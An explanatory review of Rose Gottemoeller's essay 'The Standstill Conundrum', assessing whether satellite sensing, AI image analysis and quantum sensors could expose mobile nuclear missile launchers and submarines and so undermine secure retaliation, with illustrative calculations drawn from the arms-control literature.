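# Rose Gottemoeller's "Standstill Conundrum": could better sensors and AI end secure nuclear retaliation?

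## What the essay argues

Rose Gottemoeller's *The Standstill Conundrum* is an essay on nuclear deterrence published in the *Texas National Security Review* in October 2021. It argues that nuclear states are losing the ability to hide the weapons they would use to answer a nuclear attack. Large numbers of sensors, combined with artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze their data, could find even moving missile launchers and submerged submarines. Gottemoeller thought that within 20 to 25 years, every nuclear power might be unable to count on striking back.

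Gottemoeller had spent much of her career negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. Her Stanford University profile, *Rose Gottemoeller*, lists her main posts as chief US negotiator of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces; under secretary of state for arms control; and deputy secretary general of NATO from 2016 to 2019. She wrote the essay for an issue in memory of Janne Nolan, a scholar of nuclear strategy who died in June 2019. *Remembering Janne* (Gavin, 2019) credits Nolan with identifying how bureaucracy and consensus shape American policy. Nolan's 2013 book *Tyranny of Consensus* described officials who stay within the accepted bounds of a debate because stepping outside them can cast doubt on their loyalty. Gottemoeller borrowed the phrase as a warning, because nuclear states have long taken their retaliatory forces for granted. She wanted Washington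 to consider what it would do without those forces, including through diplomacy.

### Retaliation and concealment

A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. If each of two rivals can be sure of retaliating, neither gains by attacking, and strategists call this strategic stability. In their *Introduction* (2026) to a later roundtable in the same journal, Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin define it similarly, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

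A state can ensure that it is able to retaliate by firing quickly or by hiding its weapons. The United States keeps its land-based intercontinental missiles in silos at locations its rivals know. Because these missiles are easy to target, they are kept on high alert so that a president who learns of an incoming attack can fire them before they are destroyed, an option called launch under attack. Russia keeps missiles on alert in much the same way, and Gottemoeller argues that each side's readiness deters the other from a disarming first strike. The drawback is that leaders would have to decide within minutes, based on data from warning systems.

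A country that can hide its nuclear forces does not have to rush to use them. A ballistic missile submarine in the deep ocean can wait out an attack and retaliate afterwards, which is why Gottemoeller compares such forces to an insurance policy. Britain and France keep their small long-range forces entirely at sea. Because they expect those forces to survive, they have never tried to match Russia's arsenal. They need only enough missiles to get through Moscow's defences.

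Russia and China have submarines too, but they rely mostly on mobile land-based missiles. Gottemoeller attributes this to geography and habit. Both are land powers with weaker naval traditions, and Russia can hide launchers in the taiga, a vast belt of northern forest. Sending a launch order to a vehicle on land is also much simpler than sending one to a submerged submarine. She admits that her account is simplified. American submarine missiles and Russian mobile missiles are accurate enough to be used in a first strike, so other countries can see them as a threat even if their owner keeps them for retaliation.

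### From more sensors to "transparency parity"

Gottemoeller's argument starts with the large networks of satellites that commercial companies are putting into low orbit. These satellites can photograph the same spot several times a day and detect what has changed, even at night and through cloud. She calls the general condition "ubiquitous sensing", in which many networked sensors, on satellites and other platforms, observe in many parts of the spectrum.

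So many pictures would swamp human analysts, but AI software could sort them quickly enough to show a commander where the launchers are while the information is still useful. Gottemoeller concedes that "real time" tracking will not come at once, but she argues that the imaging and analytical tools already exist and that Russia and China will lose the concealment of their mobile missiles in the foreseeable future. She is more tentative about submarines. For years she doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but progress in quantum sensing had lately made her wonder.

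All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are trying hard to stay at the front of these technologies, and Gottemoeller predicts that they will "endeavor and succeed". Because they will keep pace with one another, she expects their retaliatory forces to lose their survivability at about the same time, between 2041 and 2046. She calls this "transparency parity", meaning that the retaliatory forces of all five would be equally open to attack. India, Pakistan and North Korea would have similar worries, but she leaves them aside.

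Gottemoeller credits the argument that concealment is disappearing to two 2017 publications, one by James Miller and Richard Fontaine and the other by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. She believes she is the first to argue that all five states could lose concealment within a similar period.

Gottemoeller uses "standstill" to describe the predicament of a state that has suffered a first strike and can no longer be sure of retaliating. The word does not refer to a moratorium on sensors or AI, and she proposes none. She calls the deployment of new technologies inevitable and insists that the United States must not fall behind in acquiring them.

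Gottemoeller makes a weaker and a stronger claim. In the essay's summary, she writes that states will no longer be able to *assure* a nuclear response, but elsewhere she describes them as *unable* to respond. A government that expects perhaps a tenth of its missiles to survive can no longer assure a response, but its enemy must still fear those missiles. Her reasons support the weaker claim, because a force that has been found must still be destroyed, and she says herself that hitting a large mobile force in real time would be extraordinarily difficult.

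Her more recent writing also fits the weaker version. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Gottemoeller wrote that neither the United States nor Russia can carry out a "splendid" first strike, one that would leave the victim nothing to retaliate with. She also recommended more mobile nuclear systems, among other investments, which suggests she did not expect mobility to become worthless soon.

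### Would all five lose concealment together?

The claim about timing is the new part of the argument and the part with the least support. A state that improves its sensors exposes its rivals' forces but leaves its own as well hidden as before. Five states would therefore lose concealment together only if each had a rival that learned, at about the same time, to find its particular weapons where they are hidden.

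Gottemoeller's own description of the field suggests that the threat is uneven. She writes that the United States currently dominates the sensing of the earth from space, and the targets that such satellites threaten are Russian and Chinese launchers. To put American submarines in equal danger, Russia or China would have to search the deep ocean, a different technical problem that she raises more as a question than as a forecast. She calls the American lead "ephemeral" because China is close behind. If China did match the American satellites, it could watch Russian launchers in the forest, but the American retaliatory force under water would be just as safe as before unless the satellites could also find submarines. Britain and France enter her argument mainly as partners who might help the United States with sensing, and their own forces would also become vulnerable only if Russia or China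 could find submarines in the deep ocean.

Gottemoeller concedes much of this when she warns of "risky asymmetries" during the transition, but she doesn't say how long the transition might last. On a scale of 20 or 25 years, a five-year gap still counts as "approximately the same time", but it is long enough for a crisis in which one side can find the other's missiles and knows that it can.

A survey that she recommends to her readers raises much the same objection. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, Roberts (2021) reviewed English-language work from universities and think tanks for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. He found that the writers he surveyed seldom say how long a technology will take to mature. He concluded that the gloomiest story in that literature is flawed because it assumes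 a "near simultaneous convergence" of problems that are in fact maturing at different rates. He expected the disruption to come chiefly from unequal capabilities, the entry of advanced systems into service at different times, and a greater risk of unwanted escalation. Roberts was writing eight months before Gottemoeller and about many technologies at once, so he was not judging her essay, but his objection bears directly on the step she added.

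Despite this objection, a lasting monopoly is unlikely if several rich and determined states pursue the same sensors, and each of them has reason to plan for the day when its own forces can be found. This supports a prediction that these states' forces will eventually be exposed, in an uncertain order, but not that they will all be exposed at the same time.

### Would equal exposure be stable?

If parity came anyway and all states were equally vulnerable, Gottemoeller writes that "one might argue" their mutual vulnerability could be stabilising. The term "mutual vulnerability" has a long history in nuclear strategy, where it usually means something else.

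*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) traces the idea through the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist with whom strategists associate it. Schelling and his colleagues worried that nuclear weapons might create pressure for a war that neither side wanted. Their remedy was a balance in which neither side could eliminate the other's nuclear forces by attacking first, so any attacker would suffer a ruinous reply. This balance keeps each country's forces safe while leaving its people exposed. Transparency parity exposes the forces too. A small example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

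Two states, A and B, are in a crisis, and each can wait or strike. The table gives A's loss in each case, from 0 (peace) to 100 (national ruin). B's losses mirror A's.

| What happens | A's loss if both forces are safe | A's loss if both forces are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strikes | 0 | 0 |
| Only A strikes | 100 | 10 |
| Only B strikes | 100 | 100 |
| Both strike at once | 100 | 80 |

If both sides' nuclear forces can survive a first strike, striking always brings ruin because the victim retaliates, while waiting brings ruin only if the other side attacks. So A has no reason to strike first, however frightened it is, and B can work this out too.

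With exposed forces, a side that strikes alone destroys most of what could hurt it and loses only 10. Peace is still the best outcome for both, and if each trusts the other to wait, both will. But let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being about to strike. A's expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 10(1 − *p*) + 80*p*, or 10 + 70*p*, if it strikes. The two are equal when *p* is one third, and above that A does better to strike. B makes the same calculation and knows that A is making it, so each side's fear increases the other's. Different numbers would move the threshold, but there will be one as long as striking first limits the damage. With safe forces, A does better to wait at any probability short of certainty.

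Gottemoeller sees this danger. Shortly before suggesting that parity might be stable, she writes that exposed retaliatory forces would face the same "use-or-lose" pressure that now drives launch under attack, and that all of them would have to stay on high alert. She does not reconcile the two statements. The only reason she gives for thinking parity might be stable is that any new weapons a country built would immediately become targets. That is a reason not to start an arms race, but it has little to do with whether a frightened government would fire first with the weapons it already has.

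Launch under attack offers a way to reconcile them. If B can detect A's missiles in flight and fire its own in time, exposure no longer means disarmament. If B manages this nine times in ten, a lone attacker's expected loss rises from 10 to 91, and most of the reward for striking first is gone. On this reading, transparency parity would make every nuclear weapon as exposed as silo missiles already are, and the world has survived their exposure for decades. But it has done so with submarines in reserve. A president who doubts a warning today can wait, because the submarines at sea would survive an attack. Under parity, any leader who waited would risk losing the means to retaliate, and a false alarm could turn a loss of 0 into a loss of 100. Launch under attack would also suit some states better than others, because it depends on getting an order to the weapons within minutes. The American,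 British and French retaliatory forces operate where Gottemoeller says communication is hardest.

The example also implies that, during the transition, one-sided exposure is less dangerous than exposure on both sides, as long as the stronger side wants no war. Suppose only B's forces are exposed. B gains nothing by striking, since A's safe forces will retaliate, so A has no attack to fear. If A prefers peace to an easy victory, neither side fires. Kroenig (2021) takes a similar position in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, arguing that new technology in the hands of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability because of who would hold it. Beijing and Moscow are unlikely to find that reassuring. A state in B's position depends on its rival's restraint, which gives it strong reason to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or build many more of them.

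Gavin gives reason to doubt that this would matter much in practice. The history he cites suggests that states' political goals matter more than their weapons' capabilities. He finds little historical evidence that surprise attacks, accidents or arms races have caused modern wars by themselves. He thinks Schelling's generation misread Pearl Harbor and the crisis of July 1914, both of which grew out of deliberate political choices. He also notes that the superpowers reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States had an overwhelming and perhaps usable nuclear advantage, and that détente broke down after the arms treaties of the 1970s had enshrined mutual vulnerability.

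The record is short, and the example is consistent with his point. Technology sets the threshold at which fear makes a first strike attractive, while politics largely determines *p*, how likely each side thinks the other is to attack. Two states on good terms could live with exposed forces for a long time. The concern is that *p* would rise in a crisis, and exposed forces would leave no margin for the increase.

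### How much she leaves open

Gottemoeller concludes that nobody can yet tell how destabilising these technologies will be, or whether they will bring an unfamiliar kind of stability. She relies mainly on Roberts, who found that essentially every hypothesis about their disruptive effects has generated a counter-hypothesis. He sorted the claims by whether they concerned peacetime, crisis or war. One hypothesis is that better targeting makes it more tempting to strike first, and the counter-hypothesis is that better survivability makes it less tempting. Another is that new tools let states act covertly and take bigger risks in a crisis, and its counter-hypothesis is that they make an enemy's moves easier to see. Roberts thought these disputes might be hard to settle because there is so little real data.

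On the question closest to Gottemoeller's, Roberts wrote that no technology available so far is sure to eliminate an enemy's capacity for nuclear retaliation completely. How reassuring that is depends on an old dispute among strategists, which Gavin also recounts. Some, most prominently Albert Wohlstetter, held that the nuclear balance was delicate and took constant work to maintain. On that view, serious doubt about whether a country's weapons would survive an attack is already dangerous, and the standstill conundrum could begin well before 2041. Others thought a handful of surviving weapons was enough to deter an attack, given what each could do to a city. If they are right, sensors would have to be almost perfect before anything important changed.

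Jessica Cox and Heather Williams are the most hopeful writers Gottemoeller cites. In *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) they reject what they call a "defeatist view" of AI as purely destabilising. They argue that armed forces will adopt AI whatever the critics say, so governments should put it to good use in early warning, in tools that help leaders decide, and in reducing bias in military planning and wargames. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) makes a related case and adds that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient.

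Better early warning would reduce the danger shown by the two-state example. A state that must launch under attack or lose its weapons needs to know whether the attack is real, so fewer false alarms would make parity safer. Better warning would not give leaders more time to decide. Greater resilience would help more, because it could restore some of the ability to retaliate that better sensors take away. Whether it does depends on how well missile launchers and submarines can evade the sensors looking for them.

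## Mobile missiles seen from space

Gottemoeller thinks concealment is already eroding on land. Russia and China carry many of their nuclear missiles on heavy trucks that can drive to a firing point, raise the missile and launch it. Lieber and Press (2017), whose *The New Era of Counterforce* she draws on, note that most countries with such launchers appear to keep them in hardened shelters in peacetime, and even during crises, and plan to send some of them out in a conflict. Rivals can learn where the shelters are, so a launcher becomes hard to find only after it leaves. Its main protection is then that the enemy doesn't know its location.

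An attacker can destroy a launcher on the move only by getting a picture of it, recognising it among other vehicles, tracking it, and striking before it drives somewhere else.

### From picture to strike

Optical cameras on satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Infrared sensors detect heat and can work in the dark, but cloud blocks them too. Radar works at night because it provides its own illumination, and it also works through cloud. The usual type on satellites, synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to produce an image that would otherwise need an impractically large antenna. It once could not image moving targets, but engineers have found ways to process the echoes to pick out a moving vehicle and show its speed and direction. None of these sensors can see a launcher inside a tunnel, and mountains can block a radar's view.

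AI helps mainly by recognising missile launchers in the data that sensors collect. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Software could learn what a launcher looks like from public photographs of China's missile parades in Beijing.

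Even very good software would raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 trucks of similar size. A program that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks. A second look with a sharper sensor would remove many of the mistakes, but it takes time. An attacker might also act on weaker evidence. Lieber and Press suggest that if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons in a war, a large vehicle near one of its missile garrisons might be enough to trigger a strike.

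Keeping track of a mobile launcher is harder still. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the 21 SkySat satellites of the American company Planet could revisit a target six times a day on average, or once every four hours, at a resolution of half a metre. Lieber and Press estimate that a typical launcher travels at about 40 km/h. At that speed, it could be 160 km away by the next pass. Planet planned up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 km.

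The area an attacker must search grows with the square of that distance. The table treats this area as a circle around the launcher's last known position and assumes, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km. In the last row, the attacker watches the launcher constantly until firing at it, but the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive from another continent.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance driven | Area of the circle | Warheads to cover it |
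|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (SkySat in 2024) | 160 km | 80,000 km² | about 2,800 |
| 48 minutes (Planet's planned fleet) | 32 km | 3,200 km² | about 110 |
| 30 minutes (missile flight alone) | 20 km | 1,260 km² | about 44 |

These figures are rough. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier, but satellite passes are unevenly spaced, and in the first two rows the missile's flight time would add to the delay. Still, at the 2024 revisit rate, an attacker would need more warheads to destroy a single launcher than the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy in total. Winter-Levy said that most unclassified models assume an attacker would bombard the area in this way, so AI would help most by shrinking the area to be bombarded. Halving the uncertainty about a launcher's position cuts the number of warheads needed by three quarters.

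Gottemoeller cites several satellite visits a day, which would let an attacker learn where launchers are based and which roads they use, but not aim at one that had started moving. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, she calls hitting a large force on the move "extraordinarily difficult" and acknowledges that some would call it impossible. She also thinks it far-fetched that an attacker could get scattered forces to fire simultaneously when its enemy could disrupt their communications.

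### The North Korean calculation

A drone already overhead could shorten the delay, and Lieber and Press's calculation relies heavily on drones. They chose a case that favours the attacker, an American-led operation against a small force of North Korean launchers. They digitally mapped the country's roads, worked out which stretches a radar satellite could see past the mountains from different positions, and calculated how often satellites pass through the useful positions.

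On average, a satellite passing within 1,500 km to either side of the Korean peninsula could see 90% of the roads, and each satellite would make about 2.5 such passes a day. Lieber and Press counted 20 military and intelligence radar satellites belonging to the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel. If all five countries shared their data, North Korean crews would have as little as 24 minutes between passes, enough to drive 16 km. (The rounded averages imply a gap nearer 29 minutes.)

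They also assumed that a satellite could detect moving trucks across a strip 150 km wide. A strip that wide, centred on a garrison, would cover every road within two hours' drive. The width comes from an experiment in which researchers used a civilian satellite to track ships. One of those researchers told Lieber and Press that the method should also work for trucks on land.

They then added aircraft. Four large surveillance drones circling 80 km outside North Korea could watch 54% of its roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could inspect 84% if each had five minutes to fly towards something another sensor had spotted. Together, the two groups could cover 97%.

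That is a share of the road network, not the chance of finding a launcher. Lieber and Press acknowledge that a crew that knew the satellites' schedule could dash from one shelter to the next between passes, but they think the short gaps would leave little room for error. Crews could also stick to roads the satellites can't see. Lieber and Press answer that this would confine the launchers to a smaller area, where the attacker could concentrate its other sensors. This is persuasive for a small country whose air defences stealthy drones might evade, but much less so for Russia, where the drones would have to cross a continent guarded by modern air defences.

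### Would it work against Russia or China?

Lieber and Press warn in a footnote against applying their results directly to Russia or China, which are larger and have different terrain, bigger arsenals and better defences. They believe that sensors are making those countries' forces more vulnerable too, but more slowly. Ludvik, reviewing their article in *Article Review 88* (2017), objected that readers could easily overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are because the caveat appears only in that footnote. He accepted that the trend they described was real. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), challenged the evidence on American submarines but did not dispute the launcher calculation.

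A decade earlier, Li (2007), a Chinese specialist, examined in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* whether a proposed American radar satellite system could follow China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that it could track them persistently, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can partly make up for not knowing where the missiles are by bombarding a wider area.

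The most detailed technical challenge is Thomas MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed constellations of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and modelled how an attacker would spread its warheads across the launchers' possible locations. He tested the results against model forces based on those of real nuclear states. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and a complete system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or already available countermeasures could still defeat it. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to meaningfully undermine the survivability of mobile missiles.

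In a later talk at Stanford, summarised in CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald added that scholars implicitly assume crews will operate launchers badly. He thought simple changes in how crews operate were enough to keep launchers survivable at the time, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable into the near future as sensors improved.

Lieber and Press had anticipated this kind of objection. They expected countermeasures but thought the hunters would usually win, because states that hunt nuclear forces tend to be richer than their targets and to lead in sensor technology. The hiding side must also defeat many kinds of sensor at once, and a precaution against one can create a weakness elsewhere. For example, a launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Extra guards around a site may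 reveal that something valuable is there.

These arguments carry more weight against North Korea than against the states in Gottemoeller's essay. Russia and China can pay for many precautions at once, and MacDonald's cheapest ones do not require them to match American technology. If their launchers remain safe, it will probably be much more because crews can hide them than because satellites are expensive. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that the price of launching a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The number of satellites launched each year rose from about 100 in the 2000s to more than 2,800 in 2023. Tracking radars need far more power than small cameras, so they will not become cheap as quickly, but a fleet of 50 is no longer extraordinary.

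### How many launchers would survive?

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, one survives on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 95% chance against each launcher, five survive on average and the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each.

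Few military operations are that reliable, and this one requires four steps in a row to succeed. If imaging, recognition, tracking and striking each work 99% of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only 96% of the time, so about four out of 100 launchers survive.

Assuming that each launcher is found or missed independently favors the defender, however. Launchers use similar vehicles, follow the same procedures and receive orders over the same networks, so a discovery that exposes one could expose them all. In an extreme case, there might be a 99% chance that the attacker has found a flaw that reveals every launcher and a 1% chance that it has found nothing. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying the whole force is now 99% instead of 37%. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy for this reason. A force that depends on it can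 go from safe to exposed almost overnight, and its owner may not know.

Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If its software was trained to recognise launchers on misleading images, it may miss dozens of them for the same reason. The attacker would have to know beforehand which of these situations it was in, and it cannot find out by rehearsing a disarming strike against the real force.

### A safer arsenal, a riskier posture

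By 2026 some American officers had begun to worry about their own launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' new mobile missile units could survive against China's military. Those units are meant to help control the sea from land, so whether they survive would tell us little about nuclear launchers hidden deep inside Russia or China. But the concern fits Gottemoeller's prediction that the American lead in sensing would not last. In the two years before Fetter and Sankaran wrote, China launched more than 400 satellites as part of a drive to use satellites for military surveillance and targeting.

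Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive these improvements. An attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying submarines, silos and mobile launchers at the same time, and the defender could restore much of the uncertainty with measures as simple as dummy vehicles or netting over roads. Lalwani drew on MacDonald's work for the discussion of launchers, so their view does not independently confirm his. They also acknowledge that some strategists would see great value in destroying most of an enemy's arsenal, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

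Their confidence depends on the defender having time to respond. A rival would see a large new fleet of satellites, but Winter-Levy pointed out that it might not notice a sudden improvement in how American software analyses intelligence the United States already collects.

A government that cannot tell whether its launchers are still hidden has reason to take precautions, some of them dangerous. Winter-Levy expected states to build more warheads and decoys, at great expense and with growing distrust on both sides. They might also drive their launchers faster, cut back on communications or let lower-ranking officers decide to fire. Each of these could help a force survive an attack but would also raise the risk of an accident.

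## Submarines and the question of transparent oceans

Quantum sensors made Gottemoeller less sceptical in *The Standstill Conundrum* that the oceans could become transparent, meaning that a rival's sensors could find submerged submarines wherever they went. Quantum sensors use the behaviour of atoms or electrons to measure very faint fields.

She later sounded more confident. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, quotes her telling the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that submarine stealth "will be difficult to sustain" as sensors of all kinds spread in and out of the water. That claim doesn't depend on quantum sensing, and she doesn't go as far as predicting transparent oceans. But her forecast of parity requires nearly transparent oceans, because otherwise the British and French forces would stay hidden.

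### Listening for a quiet machine

Navies find submarines mainly by sound, which travels well in water. A nuclear submarine always makes some noise, because its machinery and propeller vibrate. Passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones that pick up this noise without giving away their own position. (Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the echo can reveal it.)

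Passive sonar can detect a loud submarine 100 to 1,000 km away, depending on conditions, according to Rand's University of Maryland dissertation, *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not* (2023). Quieter machinery, rubber coatings and better propellers have cut that range sharply. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between Japanese islands. In that study, a long seabed array would detect a slow submarine at a range of 5 to 63 km, and an array towed behind a ship at only 1 to 6 km. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

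Ocean conditions also affect what sonar can detect. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water is shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

AI could help sonar operators tell a faint submarine from the noise around it. Sonar software must make this decision thousands or millions of times an hour. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000, it will raise 240 false alarms a day. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more real submarines. Software trained on recordings could do better on both counts and process far more sound than a human crew. But it would need recordings of the submarines it is looking for, and it could not recover a sound that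 ocean noise had completely masked.

### Why better magnetometers add so little range

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field, and aircraft already carry magnetometers to detect the distortion. Many quantum magnetometers use atoms or electrons, which act like tiny spinning magnets. The axis of each one wobbles at a rate that depends on the magnetic field around it, so the instrument can determine the field's strength by measuring that rate, often with a laser.

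Submarines are hard to detect magnetically from far away because their magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. At twice the distance, the field is one eighth as strong. Detection range therefore grows only with the cube root of the sensor's sensitivity, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect a submarine ten times as far away.

Rand asked whether quantum sensors could overcome this. She cites Gottemoeller's essay among the recent warnings that submarines might become vulnerable. She used the best laboratory sensitivities to calculate how far away each type of sensor could detect a 171-metre American Columbia-class submarine. To limit false alarms, she required a signal ten times as strong as the faintest one the sensor could register. She also assumed that the navy had removed 99% of the submarine's magnetic signature, mainly by demagnetising the hull in port.

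| Type of magnetometer | Sensitivity compared with the helium type | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, already in military use | 1 | 200 m |
| Diamond with built-in defects | about the same | 200 m |
| Cold atoms | 1/100 | 40 m |
| Superconducting loop (SQUID) | 1,000 times | 1,800 m |
| Atomic vapour (SERF) | 10,000 times | 3,800 m |

The two most sensitive types, superconducting loops and vapour sensors, are also among the oldest. The loops usually need extreme cooling and lose sensitivity when they move, and the vapour sensors work only within a narrow range of conditions. Newer designs may be easier to use at sea, but Rand estimates that their range is no greater than that of the helium sensors navies already carry on aircraft.

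Even a perfect instrument would pick up the ocean's magnetism. Rand cites an estimate that a submarine 100 metres long produces a field of about 1.65 nanotesla at a distance of 1 km. At 10 km, the field falls to 0.00165 nanotesla. The earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla, but it is fairly steady, so software can subtract it. Tides and other influences add a changing background of 1 to 100 nanotesla, which is much harder to remove.

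AI could help by learning how this background behaves, and a network of sensors could cancel disturbances that reach all of them at once. But the cube law again limits how much these gains would extend the range. One proposal that Rand cites, linking quantum sensors through entanglement, might cut background noise by about 25%, which would extend the range by only about 10%. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also concluded that these sensors would have limited strategic impact because of the cube law and the noise.

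### A million buoys

Rand then estimated how many sensors it would take to watch the whole ocean. She used a maximum range of about 10 km, which assumes that the submarine hides its magnetism much less well than in the table. (If the navy removed only 90% of the signature, the field would be ten times as strong and the best sensor would reach about 8 km.) A sensor with a 10 km range covers about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²), so covering 300 million square kilometres of ocean would take roughly 955,000 sensors, which Rand rounded to a million floating buoys.

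The count rises with the square of any loss in range:

| Detection range | Area each buoy covers | Buoys for 300 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 314 km² | about 1 million |
| 3.8 km | 45 km² | about 6.6 million |
| 1 km | 3.14 km² | about 95 million |

Stefanick puts the practical range of magnetic detection at about 1 km, which is the bottom row of the table. All three buoy counts are slightly too low because circles that only touch leave gaps, and closing those gaps takes about a fifth more buoys. Crews would also have to recalibrate the buoys and repair damage from storms, marine life and enemy navies.

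An attacker would need to watch only part of the ocean. Stefanick says American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres. Covering 30 million of them would take about 95,000 buoys with a detection range of 10 km, or 9.5 million with a range of 1 km. A rich state could conceivably deploy 95,000 buoys, but that figure assumes a laboratory sensor and a badly demagnetised submarine.

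Moving sensors could cover more water, but the submarine may move into an area they have already searched. In the simplest model that Stefanick describes, the chance of having found a submarine after time *t* is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. One full sweep gives a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes three sweeps, and reaching 99% takes more than four, even if the submarine doesn't try to escape.

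Rand's projection covers only the ten years from 2023, so it ends well before Gottemoeller's window of 2041 to 2046. The cube law will still apply then, but the price of buoys and drones may be very different.

### Following a submarine from port

Satellites can see a submarine in port, so a rival could wait outside and follow it when it leaves. This would take roughly one tracker per submarine at sea. Rand counts 14 American missile submarines, four British and four French, so Russia or China would need a couple of dozen trackers at most, plus replacements, instead of a million buoys.

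The US Navy used this method during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of its Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and know exactly where they were. American attack submarines could do this because they were much quieter than their targets. So a country's submarines can become vulnerable even if the oceans do not become transparent, provided its rival has a large enough lead in quietness. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China.

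Without it, a tracker can easily lose its target. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the tracker must manoeuvre to work out the range. It must also match the target's speed while staying quiet. Nuclear submarines can travel at 20 knots or more (37 km/h) and stay on patrol for two months, while underwater drones run on batteries. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead the tracker past friendly sensors, a manoeuvre that CIA analysts called "delousing".

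When a tracker loses contact with a submarine, the area it must search grows with time, as it does for a satellite hunting for a missile launcher. At 20 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of 4,300 square kilometres after an hour and about 2.5 million after a day. It would make more noise at that speed, but even at 5 knots the area after a day is about 155,000 square kilometres.

Suppose a tracker has a 1% chance each day of losing the submarine it is following, and can't find it again once it does. It would have only a 55% chance of still being in contact at the end of a 60-day patrol. The attacker needs contact with every submarine at sea at once, and it can't be sure of having that during a crisis, when crews try harder to evade tracking.

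Geography also gives Russia and China some protection. They keep their missile submarines mostly in waters close to home, where their own aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can threaten any American submarine that searches for them. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the defenders more than the forces hunting the submarines, because equipment is easier to install and maintain near one's own coast. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, which covers much of the period Gottemoeller considers.

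### Sanchez's wider survey

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, assesses the wider set of technologies in this debate. He concludes that only one of them, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection. He expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

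An MIT seminar on this work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, described his method and reasons. He made order-of-magnitude estimates to find out whether a technology falls short by a factor of two or of a thousand, without trying to predict its exact performance. He judged that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection now, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. His forecast for sonar is based on published results. Classified systems may do better, and no outside study can determine by how much.

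Stefanick, for example, calculated how much power a satellite's laser would need to detect a submarine. A satellite in low orbit moves about 7,000 metres a second. To hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three laser pulses as it passes over, the satellite must fire about 2,000 pulses a second. If each pulse needs one joule to produce a readable reflection, the laser needs about 2 kilowatts, a fifth of the minimum power of a laser weapon.

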